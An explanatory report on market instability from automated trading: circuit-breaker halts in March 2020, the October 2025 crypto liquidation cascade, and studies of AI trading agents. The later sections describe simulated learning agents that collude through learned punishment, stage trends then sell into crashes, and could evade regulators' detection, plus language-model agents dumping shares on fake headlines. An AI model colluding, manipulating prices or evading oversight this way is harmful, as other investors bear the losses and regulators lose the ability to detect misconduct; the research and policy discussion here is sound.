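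These two days are evidence against an irresistible pull, but they do not rule out a weaker one that made each fall somewhat faster. The World Federation of Exchanges tested for this more directly and found that traders tended to avoid trading aggressively just before the halts. But three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, and on 16 March there was only one second of regular trading beforehand. Only 18 March, when prices slid for about two hours before the halt, had a long period of regular trading in which to look for a rush.

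The final version of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) avoids this shortage of halts by using all E-mini trading between 2013 and 2020 and measuring how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. As the market approached a threshold, volatility rose at an increasing rate, trading volume rose and sharp falls became more likely, as the paper's model predicts. But a market near a threshold has already fallen a long way, and volatility generally increases after large falls even where there is no breaker. The two effects are difficult to separate, especially because the market came close to the 7% threshold on only a handful of days, nearly all in March 2020.

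The evidence is therefore inconclusive on whether the US circuit breaker has a magnet effect. If there is one, it was too weak to trigger a second halt on any of the four halt days in March 2020.

### Why the US halts went better

The most obvious difference from China is that the US thresholds were further apart. After a US halt, prices had to fall another 6.5% to trigger the next one, which would have lasted only 15 minutes. US investors who waited were therefore unlikely to find themselves unable to trade for the rest of the day, so they had less reason to sell at once.

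Preparation probably helped too. The US exchanges ran industry-wide tests of the breaker four times a year, whereas the Chinese market reached both thresholds on the first day of the rule. On three of the four US days, investors had also seen signs of a large fall in overnight futures trading. Even so, some US firms were at first unsure how the exchanges' procedures for entering and cancelling orders differed. Shares reopened fastest after the fourth halt, partly because firms had more practice by then.

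The mix of investors may also have mattered, since individuals do most of the trading in Chinese shares, while professional firms dominate in the United States. In almost all groups of US shares and funds, the five most active firms accounted for a larger part of the trading in the reopening auctions than in the opening ones. The reopenings worked in March 2020, but this concentration means that their success may depend on a few firms being willing and able to trade.

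These explanations cannot be tested separately, because the two countries differed in all of these respects at once. The news also differed. The US Federal Reserve cut interest rates almost to zero on 15 March and announced support for short-term lending on 17 March, so a calmer market later that week might have had little to do with the halts.

A market-wide halt leaves no US shares trading normally for comparison, so it is especially hard to know what prices would have done without the halt. Chen sees no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning as its fall approached 7% in March 2020, and thinks it "probably would have been fine without the trading halts". That is as hard to prove as the exchanges' view that the halts calmed the market. The index fell further after all four halts, so they did not stop the decline, but they may have slowed it or prevented a worse one.

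Pauses in individual shares offer better evidence because they are much more common and leave other shares trading. Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, found that suspending a share did not necessarily improve later trading in it, but in falling markets it helped stop poor trading conditions from spreading to other shares. In August 2015 pauses seem to have done the opposite for some US funds, whose prices could not return to the value of their holdings while trading was suspended. A pause may protect other markets when traders can value the assets there without the suspended asset's price, but do harm when they need that price or need to trade the suspended asset as a hedge.

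## Automatic liquidations in crypto markets in October 2025

Crypto exchanges operate around the clock and have no common circuit breaker. When a borrower's collateral runs low, a program called a liquidation engine sells the position immediately. According to the most widely quoted count, these engines closed more than $19 billion of positions in about a day on 10 and 11 October 2025. Some of their sales lowered the value of other traders' collateral. When losses exceeded the money set aside to cover them, exchanges also closed profitable positions.

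### From a leveraged position to a forced sale

Most of these traders held perpetual futures, contracts that follow a token's price and never expire. Buyers and sellers pay each other a regular sum, called the funding rate, which keeps the contract's price close to the token's. In *Autodeleveraging*, Chitra (2025) reports that exchanges offer leverage of up to 125:1 on these contracts, compared with about 10:1 to 15:1 for index futures at CME.

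Suppose a trader posts $1,000 of collateral and buys contracts on 100 tokens at $100 each, a $10,000 position with leverage of 10:1. At a price of p, the trader's equity is 1,000 + 100(p − 100), or 100p − 9,000. The exchange requires equity of at least a set fraction of the position's value, called the maintenance margin. If that is 1%, the engine steps in when

100p − 9,000 = 0.01 × 100p

which gives a liquidation price of $90.91. For a buyer who paid p₀ with leverage L, and a maintenance margin of m, the general formula is

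p₀ × (1 − 1/L) / (1 − m)

The collateral runs out at $90, so the engine has to sell before the price falls another 91 cents. If the price drops suddenly and the engine gets only $88, the loss is $1,200 and the collateral covers $1,000. The exchange normally pays the remaining $200 from an insurance fund.

To avoid liquidating traders over a single unusual trade, exchanges value positions at a mark price, which smooths out brief jumps. Binance's mark price is an index of the token's price plus a one-minute average of the gap between the futures price and that index, according to its *Important Updates on Mark Price Calculation of Futures Contracts* (2025).

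Now suppose that other traders each bought 100 tokens with 10:1 leverage, at $99, $98, $97 and so on, and that each forced sale lowers the price by $1.

| Bought at | Liquidation price | Price before the sale | Price after the sale | Collateral left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $90.91 | $90.91 | $89.91 | $41 |
| $99 | $90.00 | $89.91 | $88.91 | $31 |
| $98 | $89.09 | $88.91 | $87.91 | $21 |
| $95 (sixth position) | $86.36 | $85.91 | $84.91 | −$9 |

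The liquidation prices are 91 cents apart and each sale lowers the market price by a dollar, so every sale triggers the next, with a feedback gain of about 1.1. The market price also falls further below the next liquidation price each time, and by the sixth sale the collateral no longer covers the loss. If each sale lowered the market price by only 50 cents, the first would leave it at $90.41, above the second trader's liquidation price, and that trader would keep the position.

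### The fall on 10 October

At 8.50 p.m. UTC on Friday 10 October, President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese imports. White's *Anatomy of a crypto meltdown* notes that US stock markets had already closed. Bitcoin fell from a high of $122,574 that day to a low of $104,783, according to CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*. The worst of the sell-off lasted about 40 minutes. CoinGecko, citing the data firm Amberdata, reports that exchanges liquidated $3.21 billion of positions in one minute.

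The $19 billion total comes from CoinGlass, a data service, and is uncertain. Amberdata counted $9.89 billion over 14 hours, about half as much. CoinGlass did not track Aster, another exchange, so its total omits some liquidations. Totals can also be too high. Garcia Seuma (2026) warns in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* that Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes every trade, records each forced trade once for each side, so a careless count doubles the total. These totals also measure the size of positions, not the money lost. The $10,000 position above would count as $10,000, although the trader lost at most $1,000.

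Smaller tokens fell much further than bitcoin. *The $19 Billion Liquidation That Shook Crypto* (cryptonewz, 2025), a copy of a CoinDesk research note, puts their average fall at about 47%. ATOM, a token worth about $4, briefly traded at $0.001 on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (The Block, 2025) reports that Binance attributed this to limit orders from years earlier that were still in the order book. Once newer bids had gone, these orders worked much like the stub quotes of 2010.

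Garcia Seuma used Hyperliquid's records to measure price impact and forced selling during the crash, then calculated the feedback gain from them. The gain was about 0.03 the day before and reached about 0.2 in the half-hour after the tariff threat. Forced sales on the order book provide a check. They totalled $644 million in that half-hour and $733 million over the whole episode, a ratio of 1.14, which implies a gain of 0.12. The dollar figures appear to cover bitcoin only. By the simple formula, a gain of 0.2 makes a fall a quarter larger, which is far from a runaway loop.

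The gain was so low partly because Hyperliquid has a backstop, a fund that takes over failing positions without selling them on the order book. The fund absorbed 63% of forced selling after the crash began, and $576 million of the $641 million in the worst minute.

However, the measurement covers only one exchange, and bitcoin trades at roughly the same price on all of them. If forced sales on several exchanges move that price, their gains add up, like those of the ten funds in the earlier example. Garcia Seuma leaves open how large this wider loop is. Liquidity was also disappearing. On Hyperliquid, the quoted price impact for six major tokens rose to between three and nine times its usual level. According to Binance's account of the crash, reproduced at length in Peker's *Uncovering Binance's Role in the October 10 Crypto Turmoil*, market makers' automatic risk controls withdrew their orders.

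### Binance's collateral prices

Binance accepted several tokens as collateral, including USDe, which is meant to be worth a dollar, and WBETH and BNSOL, which represent ether and SOL that Binance has locked up to earn rewards. Holders can redeem WBETH and BNSOL for the original tokens. Binance nevertheless valued WBETH and BNSOL at their prices on its own market (Binance, 2025).

On the evening of 10 October those prices collapsed. Galaxy's *Crypto’s Most Violent Flash Crash Yet* reports that USDe fell to about $0.65 on Binance while it traded at a dollar on most other exchanges. WBETH fell to about $430, though ether never traded far below $3,400. A trader who needed $10,000 of margin might have posted 10 WBETH, worth about $35,000. At $430 each, they counted as $4,300, so the engine could liquidate the account even if the trader's other positions had lost nothing. Any WBETH sold on Binance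 as a result lowered the price that Binance used to value other traders' WBETH.

The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?* reports an estimate that sales of $60 million to $90 million of USDe forced $500 million to $1 billion of liquidations on Binance. The estimate is hard to check because Binance does not publish data on individual accounts. Bitcoin and ether had already reached their lows by about 9.21 p.m., and the severe mispricing began after 9.36, so the collateral problem did not start the crash. By Binance's figures, about three-quarters of the day's liquidations came before the mispricing began. The remaining quarter is large enough that the collapse in collateral could still have made matters considerably worse. This is also the view of Galaxy, a crypto investment firm with a financial interest in both Binance and Hyperliquid.

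A second fault made it harder to avoid liquidation. Transfers between accounts on Binance slowed for 33 minutes from 9.18 p.m., and Binance's *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* acknowledges that the delays kept some users from adding collateral in time. Binance refunded $328 million to users affected by the two faults and offered about $300 million more in goodwill payments.

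Binance had announced on 6 October that it would value WBETH and BNSOL by what holders could redeem them for. It brought the change forward to 11 October, but the liquidations had happened the day before. Galaxy doubts that this is a complete solution. If Binance could not honour redemptions, the formula would still value the tokens at their full redemption price, and traders could borrow against collateral that nobody wanted to buy. An average of prices from several exchanges would be less exposed to either problem, if the token trades actively on more than one.

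### Closing the winners' positions

Every perpetual contract has a buyer and a seller, so one trader's unpaid loss is another's unpaid profit. If the insurance fund can't cover the loss, the exchange uses auto-deleveraging (ADL), which matches the failing position directly with a profitable one on the other side and closes both at a price the exchange sets. No order reaches the order book, so the closure doesn't push the price down further, but the profitable traders lose their positions.

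Many of those positions were hedges. Suppose a trader has bought 100 tokens on one exchange and sold contracts on 100 tokens on another, all at $100. If the price falls to $80, the loss on the tokens and the profit on the contracts cancel out. If the second exchange then closes the trader's short position, a further fall to $70 costs the trader $1,000 that the hedge would have covered. A recovery would bring a profit, but the trader had hedged to avoid betting on the price. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* reports that some of the best-hedged short positions shrank or disappeared in this way. If the trader had also borrowed to buy the tokens, the first exchange might liquidate them before the profit from the second arrived. ADL that avoids forced sales on one exchange can therefore cause them on another.

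In auto-deleveraging (ADL), most exchanges rank winning traders by profit multiplied by leverage and close the highest-ranked positions first. Chitra estimates that exchanges using this method handle well over 95% of trading in perpetual futures. On 10 October, Hyperliquid made 34,983 ADL trades, affecting 19,337 accounts, and closed $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes. Chitra estimates that losing accounts fell about $100 million short of covering their losses, and that ADL took between $45.0 million and $51.7 million more profit from the winners than necessary. The estimate relies on a partial reconstruction, and Chitra had to correct an earlier version that counted traders' collateral as well as their profits.

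*Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) separates the decision of how much of the shortfall the exchange pays from the decision of which traders bear the rest. Chitra proves that no rule for the first decision can fully protect the exchange's solvency, its future revenue and fairness to traders at once. Recovering the money quickly means taking most from the largest winners, who also tend to pay the most in fees, while sparing them leaves the exchange with the loss.

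To illustrate the second decision, suppose two traders each have a short position of 100 tokens at a price of $80. One has $800 of equity and leverage of 10:1, and the other has $1,600 of equity and leverage of 5:1. The exchange has to close 80 tokens' worth of these positions.

| Rule | Closed for the 10:1 trader | Closed for the 5:1 trader |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking, with the 10:1 trader first | 80 | 0 |
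| Equal percentages | 40 | 40 |
| Water-filling | 60 | 20 |

Chitra proves that equal percentages are the only fair rule under some basic conditions, one of which is that traders can't gain by splitting a position across several accounts. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) instead treats the choice of rule as a problem of minimising the exchange's risk. Water-filling reduces that risk by cutting the highest leverage down to a common level, here 4:1, so that the next price move is less likely to bankrupt anyone.

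In *Path-Independent Deleveraging Rules*, Schlegel and Mamageishvili (2026) describe a range of rules between equal percentages and water-filling. They recommend choosing the most equal rule that keeps risk below a set limit. When they replayed 10 October in 18 Hyperliquid markets, many of these rules spread the burden more evenly than the actual auto-deleveraging (ADL) and left less risk. The replay assumes that nothing else would have changed.

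None of these rules would have identified the hedged trader, because they use only positions and equity on the exchange itself. Cutting positions by equal percentages would at least have left most hedgers with part of their hedge.

### Would a common halt have helped?

When the S&P 500 falls by 7%, trading in US shares stops on every exchange. The law firm Seward & Kissel points out that each crypto exchange has its own system for halting trading, or none.

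There is a reasonable case for a short pause. Bitcoin reached its low half an hour after the tariff threat and then rebounded, so many of the forced sales were made at prices that did not last. A pause would have given traders time to add collateral and market makers time to return. Wilson (2025), in *If DeFi is the Future of TradFi, What Did Friday Teach Us?*, suggests that crypto exchanges explore very short halts, but warns that pauses can interfere with managing risk. Wilson, who runs DRW, a trading firm active in crypto, opposes fixed limits on price moves.

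If only one exchange halts trading, the price can keep moving on the others. Suppose the exchange in the first example halts at $92, and the token is trading at $85 elsewhere when the exchange reopens. The trader has lost $1,500 on $1,000 of collateral, and someone else has to cover the remaining $500. If trading had continued, the engine might have sold near $90.91 with no shortfall. If the price had recovered to $95 by the reopening, the trader would have kept the position. An exchange that halts alone is therefore betting that the price will recover, and traders who were using it to hedge have to share that risk.

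dYdX, an exchange run by a network of independent operators, halted by accident. At about 9.35 p.m. UTC, a fault in the handling of one liquidation stopped the whole network. dYdX's *October 2025* (2025) reports that liquidations and price updates also stopped, that trading resumed only about eight hours later, and that some prices were out of date for a while after the restart. dYdX invited affected traders to submit claims. Because the halt began about a quarter of an hour after the market's low, it shows the costs of being stuck while other exchanges stay open but reveals little about whether an earlier pause would have softened the fall.

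Pausing trading on all the large exchanges for a few minutes might well have helped, but they operate in many countries and no shared regulator could order it. An exchange could more easily pause only its liquidations when its own price is far from prices elsewhere. That would have suited the mispriced collateral on Binance, but not the fall in bitcoin, which happened on all exchanges at once.

### What exchanges changed

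Binance focused on its pricing. Soon after the crash, it added redemption values to the index for the three tokens and set a minimum price for USDe in that index. AMBCrypto reports that Binance later said it had also tightened its limits on price deviations, made better use of other exchanges' prices, improved its circuit breakers and expanded its stress tests. For futures on company shares, Coinlive reports that in May 2026 Binance replaced its fixed weekend and holiday index price with a moving average of order-book prices. The moving average is more responsive, but if the order book is Binance's own, trading there can again influence the price that triggers liquidations. ADL has changed less, and Schlegel and Mamageishvili found in November 2026 that exchanges still had no settled rule for sharing the burden.

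Prices from outside an exchange can also be unreliable. On 28 July 2026, a single share of the chipmaker SK Hynix traded about 30% below its previous close in the opening seconds of a Korean pre-market session. According to Galaxy, that price fed into a futures contract on Hyperliquid with leverage of up to 10:1. TradeXYZ, the firm that ran the contract, used a smoothed mark price that fell by only 18.7%, but that was still enough to wipe out traders at the highest leverage. The engine liquidated roughly $60 million of positions, and auto-deleveraging (ADL) closed some profitable shorts. Buyers returned to the Korean market about two minutes later. More price feeds would not have helped, because they all relied on the same Korean order book. TradeXYZ promised to cover the losses as a one-time decision.

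A year after the crash, the danger seems to have moved towards smaller tokens. Orders within 1% of bitcoin's price were worth about 75% more than on the day of the crash, according to 中财网's *10/10闪崩一年后 比特币和以太币流动性已重建* (2026), a Chinese news report. For a group of smaller tokens, orders within 5% of the price had shrunk by about a third since the start of 2025. Daodu (2026), in *Altcoin Leverage Is Still Near This Year's High*, reports that more than 40% of the larger tokens other than bitcoin had leverage close to the year's peak. Thinner order books and higher leverage both increase the feedback gain.

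## Learning algorithms that profit from instability

The programs in the earlier cases followed fixed rules, and other traders made money by anticipating them. Some institutions sold ahead of the portfolio insurers in 1987, and traders bought volatility futures ahead of the leveraged and inverse funds in 2018. A learning algorithm could find such opportunities by trial and error, without being told to look for them. In simulated markets, learning algorithms have stopped competing with each other and created price bubbles for profit. It is much less certain that they would do so in real markets.

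### How Q-learning works

Most of these experiments use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a table with a row for each state it might face and a column for each action it could take. Each entry, or Q-value, estimates the present and future profit from taking that action in that state. After each action, the agent updates one entry:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + ρ × best Q in the next state)

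Here α is the weight on new experience and ρ is the value now of a dollar received next period. Suppose α is 0.01, ρ is 0.95 and the old entry is 100. If the agent earns 10 and the best entry in the next state is 110, the entry rises to 100.145. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but it sometimes picks one at random, and does so less often over time. It needs no information about how the market works or who else is trading.

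### A market with two informed traders

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put Q-learning agents into a standard model of trading. Each period brings a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire. The agents act as speculators who know what the asset will be worth, and three other kinds of trader do not:

- Noise traders buy and sell at random.
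- A group of investors buys when the price is below the asset's long-run average value and sells when it is above, ignoring any news.
- A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders, weighing the cost of holding inventory against the risk of setting a wrong price.

The main experiments have two speculators. Each speculator's table covers 3,100 states and 15 possible order sizes. A state combines the last period's price and value with the current value.

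The speculators might gain from holding back. Suppose they learn that an asset usually worth $10.00 is now worth $11.20, and that every 100 shares they buy raise the price by one cent.

| | Shares bought by each | Final price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 and 4,000 | $10.80 | $1,600 and $1,600 |
| Both act as a cartel | 3,000 and 3,000 | $10.60 | $1,800 and $1,800 |
| One breaks ranks | 4,500 and 3,000 | $10.75 | $2,025 and $1,350 |

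In the first row, neither speculator could earn more by changing only its own order. In the second, the two orders maximise joint profit, but either speculator could gain $225 by buying more. Dou and colleagues measure collusion by where the agents' profits fall between these benchmarks, on a scale from zero for competition to one for a perfect cartel.

### Learned punishment and learned caution

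When there was little random trading, the agents scored about 0.75. Their profits were about 10% above the competitive level, while a perfect cartel of two would have earned only 12.5% above that level.

The agents reached this point in stages. While they all chose mostly at random, large orders seemed to pay best. Once they all traded aggressively, profits fell, and so did the Q-values of large orders. Through occasional random trials, the agents then found that small orders paid better after a period in which the price had moved only moderately. Small orders keep price moves moderate, so that state kept recurring. After a large price move, aggressive trading still had the highest Q-value. This works like a threat, because an agent that buys too much moves the price and sets off a period of competition.

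Dou and colleagues tested this by forcing one trained agent to trade more aggressively for a single period. That agent earned more and its rival earned less. In the next period, both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. In the example, a speculator gains $225 by trading more aggressively, but two rounds of competition would then cost that speculator $400.

The agents could not tell a rival's order from a random one. Inserting a tiny unexpected order from the noise traders had no effect, but three larger orders of different sizes all set off about the same response. The most convincing test removed the last period's price from the agents' tables, so they could not react to each other's trading, and the collusion score dropped to zero.

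When much of the trading is random, an agent can infer little from the last price about what a rival did, so this mechanism stops working. The agents still earned more than the competitive profit, but for a different reason. Suppose a cautious order always earns $10, while an aggressive one is equally likely to gain $112 or lose $88, an average gain of $12. If α is 0.01 and the agent ignores future periods, three losses in a row lower its estimate for the aggressive order from $12 to about $9. The agent switches to the cautious order and rarely finds out that it was wrong. Three gains in a row raise the estimate to about $15, but the agent keeps using the order, so later results correct the error. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, especially for aggressive orders, because their results vary most.

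Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Collusion was weakest at intermediate levels of noise, where neither mechanism works well. It also tended to weaken as the number of speculators rose from two to nine.

Both mechanisms made the market less liquid and its prices less informative. In the example, the price stops 60 cents short of the asset's value under a cartel, compared with 40 cents under competition. At low noise, nearly all of the speculators' profit came from the investors who ignored news, but at high noise, almost a fifth came from the noise traders.

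### Starting a trend and selling into it

These agents react to past results without planning ahead. The same three researchers study agents with more foresight in a second paper, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, which Dou presented in March 2026. According to Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, these agents learned to buy together when an asset's value rises, until the price is above that value. Momentum traders, who buy what has recently gone up, push the price higher still. The agents then sell together as the price falls back. Goldstein's conference slides, published by the European Central Bank (ECB, 2026), call this second stage a "crash-like reversal". The agents never communicate, and the simpler Q-learning agents did not behave this way.

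A simplified example shows when this is profitable. A share trades at its fair value of $100, and every 1,000 shares bought or sold move the price by 10 cents.

1. The speculators buy 20,000 shares. The price rises to $102, and they pay $101 on average.
2. Momentum traders buy 5,000 shares for each dollar of that rise. Their 10,000 shares push the price to $103.
3. The speculators sell their 20,000 shares. The price falls to $101, and they receive $102 on average.

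The speculators make $20,000. The momentum traders paid $102.50 on average, and they lose $20,000 if they sell as the price returns to $100.

If the speculators buy Q shares, each share moves the price by λ, and g is the feedback gain from momentum traders, the profit is

gλQ²

Without momentum traders, the speculators only break even, because their selling reverses the effect of their buying on the price. Their profit comes from the same feedback gain that worsened earlier sellers' losses.

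Arbitrageurs who sell overpriced shares reduce the scheme's profit to (g − h)λQ² if their sales reverse a fraction h of the initial rise before the speculators close their positions. In the example, arbitrageurs would eliminate the profit by selling 10,000 shares at the second step. The scheme therefore requires strong trend-following and weak arbitrage.

It also works best with only a few large speculators. If two of them hold 10,000 shares each, the first to sell makes $15,000 and the second only $5,000, so each is tempted to sell early. According to Goldstein, the agents stay together through something similar to the punishment in the first paper, though more complicated. This is probably harder in a larger group, where one trader's early sale is harder to detect from the price.

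### Would it happen in a real market?

The experiments may overstate how easy collusion is. The agents in the first paper could choose only among order sizes close to the two benchmarks. In the example with two speculators, their choices would run from 2,900 to 4,100 shares. Two speculators choosing at random from that range would average about $1,736 each, a collusion score of 0.68. A score of 0.75 is therefore weak evidence of collusion by itself.

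At low noise, the other tests make up for this, because the agents punished each other, and they stopped colluding when they could no longer see past prices. The evidence at high noise is weaker. Profits did rise slightly when the researchers increased the noise further, which would be expected if the agents had learned caution but not if they were choosing at random.

Training also took between 20 million and 50 billion periods, in a market whose basic conditions never changed. An agent that made one decision a second during US trading hours would need more than three years to complete the shortest training run and about 8,500 years to complete the longest. Firms can avoid the wait by training in a simulator, but each firm then trains its agent separately. An agent that has learned to punish large price moves may never settle into cautious trading with a rival whose normal orders cause such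 moves. Firms that buy the same software, or train in the same simulator, are more likely to develop compatible strategies.

Goldstein argues that such experiments are more reliable than experiments on people. People may behave differently in a laboratory than outside it, but algorithms "do not know the difference between the two". This removes one source of error, but the simulated market may still not resemble a real one. In the first paper, changing the amount of noise was enough to replace one kind of collusion with another. The paper is more cautious than Goldstein's summary, since it presents the work as a proof of concept and calls for simulated markets fitted to real data.

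Real agents would also face cleverer rivals. The forced-trading experiment suggests how a fully rational one would act. At low noise, numerical tests found no small change of strategy that would make an agent better off, so a rational rival might join in. At high noise, the other agent did not retaliate when its rival deviated. A rational rival could therefore buy 4,500 shares to the other's 3,000 in every round and earn $2,025 each time. The price would then stop 45 cents short of the asset's value, close to the competitive gap of 40 cents. Learned caution should therefore do much less harm once even one firm has a better algorithm.

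The behaviour of agents based on deep learning is harder to predict, and Dou and colleagues leave it for future work. These agents replace the table with a neural network, so they can take in far more information. More capable agents would not necessarily compete harder. In the first paper, agents with longer records of past prices and orders colluded more when noise was low, and the collusion persisted when the market maker also used Q-learning.

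No one has confirmed a case of trading algorithms learning to collude or manipulate prices in a real market. This is only mildly reassuring, because researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. Some uses of reinforcement learning are public, such as an SEC-approved order type on Nasdaq. Agents that act with little supervision still seem to be rare. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports a survey of UK financial firms in which 22% had deployed agents with conditional autonomy and 2% with broad autonomy. The survey covered all kinds of financial work, not only trading.

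### Why rules about intent fit poorly

The columnist Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion" in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025), asking how there can be secret agreements without agreements, or wrongdoing without intent. His objection is reasonable as a point about ordinary language, and it applies best to learned caution, which involves no threat. But the choice of word does not change how much the investors on the other side lose.

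Brown's objection is also the legal problem. Regulators have traditionally looked for evidence of communication or intent, because they believe people can rarely sustain collusion without talking to each other. The case against Navinder Sarao, for example, depended on his intent to cancel orders. A Q-learning agent leaves only a table of numbers as evidence, and its owner may have asked it only to make a profit.

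A rule could instead judge algorithms by their effect on the market, but that effect would be hard to interpret. In the example, a regulator would see two firms buying 3,000 shares each. To decide that they should have bought 4,000, it would have to know what the firms knew about the asset's value. Traders can also have a legitimate reason to place small orders, because doing so limits their own price impact.

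Examining the algorithm directly is more promising. A regulator could run several firms' agents together in a simulator, force one to trade more aggressively and see whether the others retaliate. This might detect learned punishment but would miss learned caution, because agents that are merely cautious don't retaliate. Dou and colleagues warn that limiting the agents' memory might also address only punishment, and could worsen the bias against aggressive orders.

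### Jonathan Hall's warnings

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, raised both collusion and instability as risks in a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*. The speech was about "deep trading agents", neural networks that choose and carry out their own trading strategies. Hall stressed that these agents were a possible future development rather than something already visible in markets.

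Hall distinguished agents that trade on what an asset is worth from agents that trade on who will have to buy or sell next. The first kind might make markets more efficient in good times but also more brittle, because firms could converge on the same best model. Hall worried more directly about the second kind. If an asset is already cheap but more forced selling is coming, these agents will sell too and push the price further below its value. They might also learn to amplify shocks. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports that Hall also warned of agents colluding in ways that evade detection.

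Hall made several proposals in the speech:

- Firms should train agents extensively, possibly including deliberate attempts to make them fail and trials in closed test environments.
- Agents should have built-in stop limits, human oversight and a kill switch.
- Managers should understand more than a simplified account of how an agent behaves, and should be responsible if it behaves differently.
- Firms could use deep learning to find trading signals but act on them with simpler, more predictable programs. Hall understood that this was already common practice.

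Stop limits and kill switches suit an agent that is losing money or sending faulty orders, as Knight's router was. They are less likely to catch an agent that has learned to manipulate prices, because its trades are profitable and each order may look normal. Making managers responsible deals better with the problem of intent, because the firm cannot excuse itself by saying that nobody told the agent to collude, but it still depends on someone noticing the behaviour.

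In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, according to MNI's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By November 2026 Hall was warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, as Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. That month the Financial Policy Committee judged that the use of such agents in systemically important functions was still limited, but that safeguards should develop as firms give them more authority.

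## Language-model trading agents in simulated and live markets

The Q-learning agents in the last section needed millions of practice rounds. A large language model (LLM) can trade without that practice, because a user can describe a strategy in plain English and let the model decide when to buy and sell. Ordinary investors can now do this with real money. Simulations suggest that a few hundred such agents holding the same share could crash a thinly traded market, mainly by selling their whole positions within minutes of each other.

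### Agents with real accounts

In May 2026 the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents to its trading platform. By late September, according to Robinhood (2026), more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents, and the agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. Many of those uses were probably price checks or research rather than trades.

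On 29 September Robinhood announced agents built into its app. The customer names an agent, chooses a model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and types instructions like "Buy $200 of Ford stock". *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that all of the firm's roughly 29 million customers would have access that week, but Robinhood's announcement said only that the agents were "coming soon" to eligible US customers. One of the cheaper models, GPT-6 Luna, is free until the end of the year, which gives many customers a reason to pick the same one.

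An agent can spend only the money in its dedicated account, and the customer has to approve each trade unless they turn that setting off. Several other firms, including eToro, Public and Coinbase, let customers connect their own agents.

Professional firms seem more cautious. In *Agents of change*, a speech for the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, found in *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) that fully autonomous trading by AI agents was "not widespread". Neither source attributes a market-wide crash to such agents, and Roberts treats agents moving into or out of an asset together as hypothetical.

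In April 2025 the US stock market reacted to a false rumour of the kind that might trigger these agents. An account with about 1,100 followers on the social network X claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500 swung from a 4.7% loss to a 3.4% gain, and it fell back when the White House denied the story. The AFM blames trading models that picked up the rumour, but does not say how much of the buying was by programs rather than people.

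### How three models reacted to a headline

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) measured how LLMs respond to such news, then simulated a market full of agents that respond in the same way. It tested gpt-5.6-luna (Luna), deepseek-v4-flash (DeepSeek) and gemini-3.5-flash (Gemini). Each model saw 108 market snapshots, three times each. A snapshot gave recent prices and a position of 300 shares, which the agent either had just bought or was holding at a 3% loss. Half of the snapshots included an unsourced headline about an SEC investigation into the company's accounts. The model had to reply with an order to buy, sell or hold.

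A second test presented the models with four hoaxes that had moved real markets. One was a fake press release in 2000 that cut the market value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion within 16 minutes. The table shows how often each model sold.

| | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake SEC headline | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| No headline, large price fall, position at a loss | 0% | up to 89% | up to 33% |
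| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account, 2013 | under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| False report of an explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | under 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Fake tweet about the drug company Eli Lilly, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

When the models sold on the SEC headline, they sold all or nearly all of the 300 shares. Luna and DeepSeek also sold in most cases when the headline reported a chief executive's resignation or a lower profit forecast. A longer prompt, in which analysts and a risk manager advised the trader, made little difference.

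Without any news, the models behaved quite differently. Luna never traded. DeepSeek tended to sell after a large fall if its position was already losing money. Gemini sometimes did the same, but often bought more if it had just acquired the shares.

Luna's caution about the Associated Press and Pentagon hoaxes looks like judgement, since it wrote in nearly all of its replies that the report needed confirmation. Gemini's caution was less useful, because it apparently came from recognising an old story from its training data and would not help with a new one. Wang and Saxena had replaced Barack Obama's name in the 2013 tweet with "the President". When they restored the name, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax.

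### Four hundred agents in one market

The simulated market trades one stock, worth exactly $100 a share, for one hour. Value traders buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above, at a rate of 80 shares a second for each dollar of difference. If other traders sell S shares a second, the price settles about S/80 dollars below $100, where the value traders buy as fast as the others sell. Each share sold lowers the price by $0.0004 at first, and this effect can grow up to fivefold as the market becomes more volatile.

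Each agent manages 300 shares and makes a decision every four minutes, about as long as one published multi-agent trading system needs to make one. The agents start at different moments, so their decisions are spread over the four minutes. They buy and sell with the probabilities that Wang and Saxena measured for one of the three models.

The market then receives one of three shocks:

- A fake SEC headline, which lowers the price by only 0.1% if there are no agents.
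- A sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes by someone else. This is 200 shares a second, and it lowers the price by 2.6% without agents.
- A sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes, or 733 a second, which lowers the price by 9.2% without agents. That is about the size of the Flash Crash.

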